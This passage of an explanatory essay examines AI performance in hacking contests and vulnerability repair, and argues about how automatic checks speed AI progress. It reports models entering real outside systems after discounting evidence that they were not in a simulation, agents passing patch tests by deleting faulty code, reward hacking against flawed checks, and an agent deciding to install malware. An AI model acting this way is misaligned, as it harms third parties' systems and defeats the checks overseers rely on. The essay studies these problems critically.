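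Wei's prediction is about growth, which none of these results measures, but an older study by Bui and colleagues gives a rough starting point. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the repair tools in that study produced a testable patch for about 20 percent of real vulnerabilities, and that about 44 percent of those patches were correct. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the agents produced a passing patch for 84 and 90 percent of the flaws, and 62 and 54 percent of those patches were correct. The checkable part of the task improved far more than the part that needs judgment, as Wei would predict. But the two studies used different software, flaws and tests, and a planted flaw may be easier to repair than a real one. Team Atlanta's 2026 test of newer agents on the contest's flaws showed that correct repair is also improving.

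## Contests against people and work on real software

Most of the trials of exploitation and repair used prepared problems, each with a known flaw and a way to check the answer. Success on these may not carry over to new problems or to real software. Contests for human hackers help test this because their problems are new and skilled people attempt them too. Real software provides a further test because its maintainers decide whether a finding is useful.

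Mayhem came last when it played against people in 2016. Language models have done far better since 2024, but their results vary greatly between contests.

### Claude's seven contests in 2025

Anthropic entered its model Claude in seven contests during 2025, most of them designed for people. Five were capture-the-flag events made up of separate puzzles. The other two were part of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), where teams keep a computer network running while professionals attack it.

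| Contest | Task | Problems solved | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDC western qualifier, February | Defend a network for 8 hours | – | 10th of 28 |
| PicoCTF, March | Puzzles for high school students | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| AI vs Human, March | Puzzles for AI and human teams | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| CCDC western regional, March | Defend a network for 16 hours | – | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF, April | Puzzles for experts | 0 | – |
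| DEF CON qualifier, April | Puzzles for experts | 0 | – |
| Airbnb, June | Puzzles for teams from technology companies | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

Claude solved 19 of 20 problems in one contest and none in PlaidCTF less than three weeks later, because PlaidCTF's problems were harder. About 70 percent of the teams that entered PlaidCTF also solved nothing, so Claude did no worse than most entrants. Its score also doesn't measure how close it came to solving any of the problems.

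The amount of human help varied. Claude made its slowest progress in the part of PicoCTF where a researcher copied problems into a chat window by hand, and did much better once it could run ordinary security tools itself. In the AI vs Human contest, the researcher responsible started Claude 32 minutes late because he was moving into a new apartment, then went back to moving while it worked alone. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have placed 22nd overall, and first among the eight AI teams, if it had started on time.

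In the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 problems in the first hour and rose to fourth place. Extra time helped the people much more than it helped Claude, which solved only two more problems over the next two days and fell behind other teams.

Some of Claude's failures had little to do with hacking. One server in the CCDC regional played an animation of an aquarium whenever anyone logged in. The animation filled the limited amount of text that Claude could process at once, and after each automatic summary Claude forgot that it had been trying to log in. Claude's CCDC places may overstate its ability. The attackers went easier on it in the qualifier, and in the regional the students had to defend physical equipment, such as security cameras, while Claude didn't.

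### How many teams did the machines beat?

The AI vs Human contest was also the first of two tournaments that Palisade Research, an AI safety group, used to compare AI agents with people. It lasted 48 hours, and its 20 problems concerned cryptography and working out what compiled programs do. According to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, the organizers chose problems that an agent could solve without connecting to other machines. Four of the seven agents that Palisade evaluated solved 19 problems. No AI team solved the remaining problem, which only about 14 percent of the human teams solved.

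Published counts of the teams in this contest range from about 150 to 403. Shapira (2026), in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, explains most of the difference by noting that 403 teams registered but only 158 solved at least one problem. The best agent, CAI, came 20th, which puts it in the top 5 percent of registered teams but the top 13 percent of those that solved a problem. Ranking it among the 158 teams is fairer, because many people register for free contests and never play.

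CAI's builders had spent about 500 hours on their system. Another team spent 17 hours adjusting the instructions for existing agents and came 33rd, so a good result did not require much engineering.

Palisade's other tournament, Cyber Apocalypse, had nearly 18,000 human players and 62 problems. CAI was again the best of the four agents, but it solved only 20 problems and came 859th, in the top 10 percent of all teams and the top 21 percent of active ones. Many of the problems required connecting to another machine, which most of the agents had not been designed to do, so the lower score reflects this limitation as well as harder problems. Palisade estimated that the agents had an even chance of solving a problem that took the top human teams about 78 minutes.

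### Agents against students

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-hour contest at an American university that gave a closer comparison of people using AI with AI working alone. The researchers wrote 17 new problems with help from a security company. Of the 95 participants, 41 joined the study and received an AI assistant that recorded their conversations with it. Meanwhile, the researchers ran four autonomous agents on the same problems, each with three different Claude models.

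The best of these 12 combinations scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32 in model fees. The students who used the assistant had often limited their own results by leaving out technical details the model needed. Some kept asking in the hope of a better answer. An agent that wrote its own instructions and ran its own tools avoided this problem.

Second place was an achievement, but most of the competitors were undergraduates, and 17 of the 41 in the study had never played in such a contest. The researchers also had 12 chances to do well, one for each combination of agent and model. Someone who had to pick one combination beforehand might have placed lower, because the results differed sharply between agents, and all four agents did badly with the weaker models.

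*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage in a 2025 student contest held in North America, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. Fully or partly autonomous entries solved more of the problems that required repeated testing than entries in which a person directed the model at each step. But teams chose how much to automate, and the organizers gave extra credit for autonomy, so stronger teams may have been more likely to automate.

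### A human team finishes first

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and training, had human-only teams and teams that used AI attempt the same 36 problems at its NeuroGrid event in November 2025. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the AI teams solved problems at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams. Among the top 5 percent of teams, the ratio fell to 1.69. The best AI teams also worked three to four times faster than the best human teams, but a human team solved all 36 problems, while the best AI team solved 32.

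These results are compatible because AI helped ordinary teams much more than it helped the best ones. Which side looks better depends on whether one compares averages, speed or the hardest problem solved. For forecasting, the results on the last four problems may matter most, but they are also the weakest evidence because they come from one team on each side.

In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 human teams had registered at least one AI agent. The company counted 93 agent accounts across 54 teams. Of those accounts, 46 were active, and they submitted 4.2 percent of the flags. AI's real share was probably higher, since a person could submit a flag that a model had found. Fifteen teams solved every problem, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024, but the problems and the entrants had also changed. Hack The Box does not claim that the agents caused the increase.

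### When everyone brings an agent

Easier contests changed abruptly in 2026. At BSidesSF, a San Francisco event with easy to medium problems, only the winning team came close to solving everything in 2025. A year later, 16 of 688 teams solved all 52 problems. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), written by a security tester who competed in both years, says that the top ten teams had automated the whole process and solved most problems within minutes of their release. The tester, who placed fifth playing alone in 2025, estimated that the same performance without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026.

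PicoCTF results show the same sudden change. In March 2025, Claude missed nine of the contest's 41 problems. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that all of the top 50 teams solved every problem in 2026. The median time before anyone solved a hard problem fell from about 40 minutes to five. Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most plausible cause, although they could not see which tools people used. The records did contain some signs of AI agents, such as wrong flags submitted faster than a person could type them.

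A contest in which dozens of teams solve every challenge can rank them only by speed, so it can't show whether the next model is better at hard problems. Some organizers have responded by excluding AI. The final of LakeCTF, a contest at the Swiss university EPFL, had ten teams and banned language models (EPFL, 2026). LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* gives two reasons: the models are "too good at solving CTF challenges," and beginners lose the motivation to learn when others get answers from ChatGPT.

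Harder contests remained difficult for AI for longer. Include Security wrote in April 2026 that AI could not solve most DEF CON problems by itself, and that it had been a major help on only two at the August 2025 final. Problems that depended on poorly documented software, or on a guess for which training data offered little guidance, remained difficult for models. Stronger models have come out since then.

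In July 2026 an AI system from the Korean university KAIST entered the final of Codegate, an international hacking contest in Seoul. It was seventh at one point on the first day (김, 2026, *"KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경"*), but finished 18th. Twenty teams had qualified for the final (박, 2026, *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지*). The fall resembles Claude's in the Airbnb contest, though the Codegate rankings were changing often. The human teams also used AI, and 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, attributes the winners' success largely to how they combined several models.

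The 2026 DEF CON contest let teams use AI in its May qualifier as long as people led the work. A Brazilian team with about 73 active members came 28th of 686 and described its experience in CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026). On one problem, an agent found a neat but incorrect pattern of 32 tones in a radio signal. The team believed in the pattern for some time, and the agents' later attempts to read a message from it all failed. On another problem, an agent correctly worked out a missing time stamp that the team's calculation needed.

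Blue Water, a team that combined six smaller ones, won the final in August with 578,103 points, against 454,797 for the runner-up. Georgia Tech, which had nine people on the winning team, doesn't mention AI in its account of the event. The result therefore doesn't show whether the best people still beat the best machines, and top teams that use no AI may have become hard to find.

### Defending a network against people

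Network defense is a harder test of judgment than puzzles, because defenders have to keep services running and decide which problems to deal with first. In April 2026, Anthropic entered the national CCDC final with a team of up to 32 agents that worked with little human help. Each of the ten other teams had eight students and had won a regional contest. The agents came seventh of 11, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026).

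Seventh of 11 is close to Claude's sixth of nine a year earlier, but the later opponents were stronger, so performance may have improved despite the similar rank. Conditions also differed between teams, since two of the seven professional attackers concentrated on the AI team while the others attacked the students. Those two relied heavily on their own AI agent, which broke into a machine on its own while one of them was out getting lunch.

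They also kept that agent under close control. Another attacker's agent decided to study a piece of malware by installing it on his computer, a plan he called "the worst idea I have ever heard."

### What a prepared problem leaves out

Models have continued to improve on prepared targets. Kovacs (2026) reported on December 2 in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. This leaves little doubt that the best models can carry out long intrusions, but it is weaker evidence about their work on systems that nobody designed as a test.

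Include Security, whose business is testing clients' systems for weaknesses, lists five differences between that work and a contest:

- A puzzle has one goal, while a tester has to look for many possible weaknesses in a large system.
- A flag proves success, but a tester has to work out whether a finding is valid. Data that seems exposed, for example, may be public on purpose.
- A puzzle may be a program of 200 lines, while a client's software can have millions and may not run on the tester's own computer.
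- The flag is all that a contest requires, but a client needs to know how serious a problem is and why.
- Breaking a contest's rules risks disqualification, while entering the wrong system on a real job can be disastrous.

All five favor AI in contests. The company adds that successful AI searches of real software often make the job more like a puzzle, by narrowing the search to a small area and describing what a flaw there might look like. The harnesses in the 2025 final did some of this too. People who prepare the problem this way deserve some of the credit for the result. But the preparation can take little work, and models may learn to do it themselves.

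Prepared problems can also make models look better because the answers are public. Shapira cites CTFusion, a test in which the success rate was 14.4 percent on published problems and 6.3 percent on fresh ones from live contests. Meta reported that its Muse Spark 1.1 model solved 92.9 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a public set of 40 professional contest problems. The two tests used different models and problems, so the gap between their results doesn't measure memorization. CTFusion's comparison of published and fresh problems is more useful, though the fresh problems may also be harder.

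In real software, finding the flaw is especially difficult. Shapira gives success rates on BountyBench, a benchmark based on real vulnerabilities, of 12.5 percent for detecting flaws, 67.5 percent for exploiting them and 90 percent for patching them. When exploiting or patching, an agent can usually start from a flaw that somebody has already pointed out. These results are older and the rates have surely risen, but they show how much an overall score for "hacking ability" can depend on which part of the job a test includes.

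### From a finding to a fix

By 2025, automated systems could find flaws in real software. DARPA reports that all seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge found at least one flaw that the organizers had not planted. Maintainers take longer to confirm such flaws. Of the 62 vulnerabilities that one finalist's system later found in open-source projects, 19 were still unconfirmed when Woeste wrote. Some maintainers may not have reviewed them yet, so these 19 were not necessarily false positives.

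The success rate of the AI scanner whose reports curl received in November 2026 depends heavily on what counts as success. Of those reports, 91 percent identified real defects, an impressive figure for a program that experts had already examined for years, but only 11 percent identified confirmed vulnerabilities.

Even at three hours each, near the low end of Stenberg's estimate, reviewing all 45 reports would take one person more than three weeks of full-time work, not counting time to repair the defects. The scanner could produce reports in parallel, but few people knew curl well enough to judge them.

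Better reports relieve only part of this burden. Maintainers spend less time rejecting poor reports, but someone still has to write, test and release a fix for each correct one. As models get better at finding flaws, a project can therefore become safer while its maintainers get busier.

A working exploit can settle some disputes about whether a flaw matters, but others remain because the exploit may depend on a setting that nobody uses. Maintainers also still have to decide which of 40 repairs to do first. Attackers have an easier decision because they need only one flaw that works on a target they care about and can ignore the rest.

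The largest public case in 2026 involved PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. On October 21, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after running audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026).

Until websites install a release, it leaves them unprotected while showing attackers what changed. The patch-based system of 2008 derived its attacks from such changes. In this case word had leaked before the release, and many people feared that attackers with AI would reach sites before the fixes did. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

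By October 26, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). Quick repairs and restricted access may have prevented it, or few attackers may have been ready to use the flaws on a large scale. Quiet break-ins can also take much longer than five days to discover. The case is evidence that widespread harm doesn't automatically follow once AI can find a serious flaw, but it doesn't show that the harm would have stayed small if defenders had reacted slowly.

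### Whether to act at all

A flag shows that a break-in worked, but not whether the model should have attempted it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four tests in which models skilled at intrusion entered real outside systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. This may reflect a bad disposition rather than a lack of ability, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) partly supports that interpretation. When the institute replayed a similar incident, the model often said, if asked separately, that attacking would be harmful, but telling it that the target was real did not make it attack less. Good judgment requires both recognizing harm and acting on that knowledge during the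 task, and a test that counts only successful break-ins doesn't measure either one.

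## How an automatic check speeds up improvement

A count of successful break-ins may leave things out, but it gives developers a number to raise. Wei and Karpathy both argue that AI improves fastest where such a number exists. An automatic check could speed up improvement by letting a system make many attempts and keep the ones that work, providing a reward for training, and giving companies a score to compete over.

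Wei claims that "virtually anything that can be measured can be optimized." He argues that quick, accurate grading lets developers take "a lot of gradient steps where each step has a lot of signal." A gradient step is one small adjustment to the numbers inside a model. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes and checks solutions to problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller ones. Such a system doesn't have to do well on other problems, because one good answer to an unsolved problem is valuable in itself.

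Karpathy (2025) argues in *Verifiability* that in the 1980s, the best way to predict whether computers would take over a job was to ask whether a programmer could write exact rules for it. He thinks the best predictor now is whether its results can be checked, and that other abilities have to come from imitating people or from what he calls the "neural net magic of generalization." Neither essay reports an experiment, so their case depends on whether the three mechanisms work as described.

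### Many attempts and a reliable check

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A system that succeeds 5 percent of the time therefore has a 99.4 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
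|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Attempts are independent if nothing carries over from one to the next. If the model reads notes from earlier attempts, which may help it, the attempts are no longer independent. The same is true if the first attempt breaks the system that later ones need.

A more common mistake is to use an average over many problems as *p*. Suppose half the problems in a set have a 5 percent chance of being solved per attempt and the other half have a 0.05 percent chance. The average is about 2.5 percent, which would imply that 100 attempts at each problem solve 92 percent of the set. They would actually solve about 52 percent, because almost all of the hard half would remain unsolved.

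Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data on 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts. The average failure rate fell much more slowly because a few problems had extremely low chances of success.

Repeated attempts can still produce large gains. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a model up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real problems reported in open-source software. It solved 15.9 percent of them with one attempt and 56 percent with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43 percent with one. The chance of success must have varied between problems, because a 15.9 percent chance per attempt on every problem would have let the model solve practically all of them within 250 attempts.

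Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts by this cheap model solved 29.6 percent of the problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by GPT-4o solved 24 percent for $39.

These gains depended on tests that could identify the correct attempts. Brown and colleagues had a small model attempt mathematics word problems repeatedly. When they increased the attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. They also selected final answers by majority vote or with a reward model, a model trained to score answers. With the method that improved more over the same range, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

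The number of attempts matters in hacking tests, as results from newer models show. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. A tester who tried only once would probably have recorded a failure. At a true success rate of 30 percent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 97 percent of the time. But three successes in ten are also consistent with a true rate of about 7 percent, and at that rate all ten attempts would fail about half the time.

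Many short attempts cannot replace one that is long enough. AISI reports that no model it tested could complete another of its networks, The Last Ones, on a budget below 30 million tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The institute estimates that this network would take a human expert about 20 hours. A hundred attempts of 10 million tokens each would presumably all have failed, despite using more than 30 times that minimum in total. AISI also found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on its two simulated networks by up to 59 percent, with no sign of leveling off.

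### When the check makes mistakes

Suppose a check passes every right answer but also passes a share *f* of the wrong ones. On any attempt, the chance of a right answer is *p*, and the chance of a wrong answer that passes is (1 − *p*)*f*. A system that keeps trying until something passes will therefore end up with a right answer with probability:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If *p* and *f* are both 5 percent, an answer that passes has a 51 percent chance of being right. More attempts make it more likely that some answer will pass, but they do not change that chance, because the formula does not include the number of attempts.

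| Chance of a right answer per attempt | Check passes 20% of wrong answers | Check passes 5% | Check passes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| 5% | 21% | 51% | 84% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |

The same check is much more trustworthy when a strong system uses it. If half of the system's answers are correct, a check that passes one wrong answer in 20 is fairly safe. If only 1 percent are correct, most of the answers the check accepts are wrong.

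Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this with two sets of programming problems. Models wrote programs until one passed the ordinary tests, and the researchers ran a larger, hidden set of tests on the programs that had passed. More of the weaker models' passing programs failed the hidden tests. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

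The researchers also calculated how many attempts were worth making if a wrong program did harm. The best number was often below ten, even when computing cost nothing, because problems differ in difficulty. Answers to easy problems tend to pass early, so after many failures the remaining problems are mostly hard, and an answer that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. If every problem had the same *p* and *f*, each extra attempt would be equally worthwhile. If a wrong answer did much more harm than a right one did good, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

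Proof checkers largely avoid this problem because they do not accept invalid proofs, and long random flags largely avoid it too. Patch tests are still prone to it. In the 2025 trial, reviewers rejected some of the patches that had passed the tests.

Searching for flaws by reading code can be worse still, because a model may have no outside check on its reports. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) ran OpenAI's o3 model on part of the Linux kernel that contained a flaw he had already found. In 100 runs, it reported the flaw eight times, reported no flaw 66 times and made 28 false reports. (These counts add up to 102, so at least one must be slightly off.) Only about two in nine of its reports were right, and someone who knew the code had to identify them. When he gave the model more code to read, it found the flaw in only one run of 100. But another report from those runs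 described a similar flaw that nobody had known about. Repeated attempts led to a real discovery without an automatic check, but an expert had to read through the reports to find it.

### Training on attempts that pass

Repeated attempts help with one problem but leave the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the results to change the model, so that it does better on later problems too. A common version works like this:

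1. The model receives a problem that a computer can check, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or a programming task with tests.
2. It writes a group of separate attempts.
3. The checker gives each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training program compares each reward with the group's average.
5. It adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, then moves on to other problems.

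The best-known early example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its training used groups of 16 attempts, according to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Nobody has to write out good reasoning for the model to copy. Karpathy, in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025), sees this as the method's main attraction, because people don't know which way of reasoning would suit a model best. Models trained this way learned to break problems into steps and to go back over their work, although the checker looked only at the final answer.

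Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the usual formula for the comparison in step 4:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is about +3.9, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

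If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, all 16 attempts in a group fail 44 percent of the time, so it still learns from more than half of its groups. At 0.1 percent, it learns nothing from more than 98 percent of them, so this kind of training is least effective on the problems the model most needs to learn.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before or only makes it better at producing solutions it already found occasionally.

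Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with the base models they started from. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many. On one mathematics benchmark, with 128 attempts each per problem, a base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version.

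Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard questions that it had occasionally answered correctly, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They concluded that the training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable and narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

Chen and colleagues reply that pass@256 is a poor test for new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost 100 percent on it. More training on that problem cannot raise the figure, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which lowers its chance of solving other problems. In their experiment, later training raised one-attempt accuracy only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Even so, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts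 became solvable during training. When they trained only on problems with no observed success, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

This reply shows that a fall in the total can hide real gains. But failing a problem 256 times does not prove that a model was unable to solve it. A model with a 0.1 percent chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77 percent of the time, so some of the apparently new abilities may have already existed but rarely led to a success.

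To help models with problems on which every attempt fails, Cai and colleagues gave them worked solutions to a few problems at or just beyond their limits, then continued with ordinary training. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training alone lowered it by half a point. This shows that a check can strengthen new ideas, but it doesn't show that a check can supply them, because the solutions came from another model.

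Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined how training had changed one small model. Training had raised its accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10 to 19.3 percent. They let the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. This changed about 4 percent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the accuracy gain. Just making the base model start with the word "Alright" recovered 35 percent of it.

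That result suggests that the base model already had most of the necessary skills. The training may still have taught it something, since a single choice can change everything the model writes afterward, and knowing which choice to make may itself be a skill.

Studies of how models combine skills also conflict. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on arithmetic puzzles with three or four numbers. With 32 attempts at each puzzle, one small model then solved nearly 70 percent of five-number puzzles and about 40 percent of six-number puzzles. In *Select and Improve* (2026), training helped a model solve longer chains of problems only if it had already seen some short chains. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found little benefit on tasks that required a skill absent from the training.

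The evidence suggests that an automatic check can help a model extend and combine skills it partly has, but is much less useful for a skill it lacks entirely. Most of this evidence comes from small models and mathematics problems, so it may not apply to the far longer training large companies now do.

The distinction between reliability and ability also matters less for long tasks. The Last Ones has 32 steps. A model that completed each step 90 percent of the time, without retries, would finish all 32 only 3 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it would finish 72 percent of the time. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but more reliable steps can still let a model finish a task it previously had almost no chance of completing.

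### Measurement attracts effort and money

A score also changes what people work on. DARPA could offer millions of dollars in prizes because it had rules for deciding who had won. Companies can use benchmark scores to compare models, advertise them and decide what to train next.

According to Karpathy, training with automatic rewards improved models so much for its cost in 2025 that companies gave it computing power they had planned to use for pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He attributes most of that year's progress to longer runs of this training on models of about the same size.

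He also says he has lost trust in benchmarks. They are almost always easy to check, so companies can build training problems that resemble them. Scores then rise faster than ability on other work, which makes progress on checkable tasks look broader than it is.

In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) refines his original claim and now attributes AI's uneven abilities to "some combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care.'" His example is chess. OpenAI's models improved greatly at it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and he believes this happened because someone decided to add a large number of games to the training data. Chess was just as easy to check before the improvement as after, so checkability alone cannot explain the timing.

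The claim that automatic checks speed up improvement is hard to test on programming, because code is easy to check but also very valuable, and the internet is full of examples to learn from. Fast progress could come from any of these advantages. Checkability may have attracted some of the investment, since companies have more reason to spend money where they can see results. But AI may improve slowly at tasks that are easy to check and have no commercial value.

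### Training against a flawed check

The share of wrong answers that pass, *f*, can change during training. With an imperfect check, the average reward is *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*, where *p* is the share of right answers. Training can raise this average by producing more right answers, which increases *p*, or by producing wrong answers that are more likely to pass, which increases *f*. A rise in the average reward does not by itself show which of the two increased.

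Suppose an agent properly repairs a flaw in 20 percent of attempts, while deleting the faulty function passes the tests 60 percent of the time. Deletion earns a reward three times as often, so training will favor it. The winning team in the 2025 contest had seen some of its agents pass tests this way.

Karpathy describes the rewards in this kind of training as "non-gameable." That is nearly true of proof checkers, but most software tests are easier to game. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained with imperfect checks may learn to exploit the weaknesses instead of solving the task. Their experiments used checks to select finished answers, not to train models, so they show that the checks have exploitable weaknesses but not how often models learn to exploit them in training.

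They also found that wrong programs that passed the tests were less readable than right ones, with worse names and comments. Karpathy similarly complains that even code that works is often bloated and awkward, and he suspects that training includes no good reward for style. If he is right, progress can be uneven within a single task, because the part that the tests cover improves faster than the rest.

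### Rewards for work that needs judgment

Developers can try to extend this training by writing a rubric, a list of specific questions for grading an answer. For a report of a software flaw, the questions might include whether it names the affected version, gives an input that reproduces the fault and explains what an attacker would gain. Another language model can grade the report, and the share of questions it satisfies becomes the reward. Unlike a flag, a rubric allows partial credit.

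A rubric, like a good test for patches, requires an expert's judgment only once, and a model can then use it to grade thousands of reports. But a report can satisfy every item and still be wrong about whether the flaw matters, and training rewards any report that persuades the grading model.

Karpathy thinks that people can make almost everything checkable to some extent. Even for writing, he suggests, a "council of LLM judges" might give reasonable results. Suppose five judges are each right 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 94 percent of the time. If they all rate long, confident answers too highly, they will make the same mistakes, and five may be no better than one. Judges based on similar models may well share this bias.

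Karpathy presents the council as a hypothetical, and there is little evidence on model judges. The reward models that Brown and colleagues tested in 2024 could not find the right answers among thousands of attempts. The 2025 contest adds little, because it had only 13 reports to judge and duplicates distorted the patch results. None of these results shows what happens when a model trains against a judge for a long time, which is a harder test because the model has many chances to learn the judge's weaknesses.

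An imperfect judge can be useful in training. If it prefers the better of two answers somewhat more often than the worse one, and its mistakes don't follow a pattern the model can learn, many comparisons can push the model in the right direction. Progress on work that requires judgment may therefore be slower and less certain, but it is possible in principle.

### Why a check was not enough before language models

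A check can select good attempts, but something has to produce them. For early exploit generators, that was people writing new methods by hand.

Brown and colleagues found a similar limit in language models. On a set of programming contest problems, a small Google model called Gemma-2B solved 0.02 percent with one attempt and 7.1 percent with 10,000. Eight models from an older family, Pythia, were given the same tests and solved none of the problems in 10,000 attempts. The researchers suspect that the Pythia models were trained on less code.

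Training has the same limit, since if every attempt in a group fails, the model has no success to imitate. Pretraining on text and code raises the chance of success above zero, and repeated attempts and rewards can then raise it further. Research suggests that hints and easier practice problems can also start the process, though both rely on help from people or other models.

This could also make steady improvement look sudden. If the chance of success per attempt rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, a system that makes 1,000 attempts goes from almost certainly failing to having a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who let it try only once would still have a 99.9 percent chance of seeing it fail.

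## Whether checkable fields have advanced faster than others

If automatic checks speed up learning, AI should have improved faster in fields that have them. Results from 2025 and 2026 mostly fit that prediction. But forecasting has improved very fast even though forecasts can't be checked quickly, and some easily scored work has improved slowly. Few studies measure progress in work that relies heavily on judgment.

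### Mathematics, programming and hacking

The steepest rise is in mathematics. Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of problems whose answers a program can check. On Tier 4, its hardest level, the best score was about 5 percent at launch in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to Latent Space and QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The problem set was revised between the two scores, but that is unlikely to explain much of such a large rise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model has also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which it could not have done by memorizing answers because none were known.

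For programming, the best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. Task length is a measure of difficulty for people, not of how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest.

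METR's tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and by May 2026 the best models had passed that limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones for the November update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

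AI models have also improved quickly at hacking. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed just over 10 percent of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and 50 percent by the time of the report. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra has since reached the maximum score on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark.

### Work that people have to grade

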